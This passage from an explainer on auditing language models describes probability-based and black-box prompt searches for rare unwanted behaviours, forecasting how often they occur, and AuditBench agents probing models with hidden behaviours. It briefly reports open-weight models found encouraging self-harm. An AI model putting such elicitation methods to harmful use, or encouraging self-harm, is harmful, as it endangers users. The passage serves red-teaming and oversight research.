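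Individual prompts are more informative. One prompt was a question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. In Llama's answer, the cape's movement and colour stimulate the animal's instinct to charge, which repeats the myth that red angers bulls. A real person might ask this, and the answer could mislead them. Another prompt was a dramatic first-person account of turning into a vampire after a bite, and the model continued the story. The judge could count that as support for the claim that vampire bites create vampires, but it is better evidence that the model will continue a fictional story.

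### How often would users see it?

A successful prompt proves that a behaviour is possible, but an overseer also needs to know how common it is. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the probability that each query produces a given behaviour. They use the largest probabilities found in a small test to forecast the risk when a model answers far more queries.

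Probabilities also help a search find rare behaviours. Suppose an unwanted response has a probability of one in a trillion under one prompt and one in a billion under another. A hundred samples from each would almost certainly not include it, so a black-box search couldn't tell the prompts apart. A search with access to probabilities could detect that the response is a thousand times more likely under the second prompt. The behaviour is at least as likely as any single response that shows it, so raising that response's probability raises the minimum probability of the behaviour.

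3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that profiles technical employers, describes how the non-profit research lab Transluce trained prompt-writing agents using a lower bound on the rate and severity of a behaviour. The agents found realistic prompts that led open-weight models to behave dangerously, sometimes by encouraging self-harm.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six recent open-weight models. The researchers found these patterns with a white-box search that evolves prompts towards a behaviour and a black-box search that generates and tests a large number of prompts. They sampled many responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some appear in 1% of responses and others in nearly all. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded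 lifeboat, and the researchers don't know why. Others can use the prompt to reproduce the behaviour, but the explanation may lie in the training data or the model's internal calculations.

The judge needed as much care as the search. An early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. Automated search tends to find such mistakes, especially when the real behaviour is rare. People therefore reviewed the search's results over several rounds, and a language model revised the judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts matched the reviewers'.

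White-box access may matter less when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an investigating agent tools for examining target models with hidden behaviours. The most effective tools had a second model write many different prompts and showed the agent all the target's responses. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity could also help, but they differ from the likelihood and gradient searches described here.

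A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because either the model may lack the behaviour or the search may be too weak to find it. For example, in the test with lower-case prompts, AutoPrompt missed many prompts that ARCA found.
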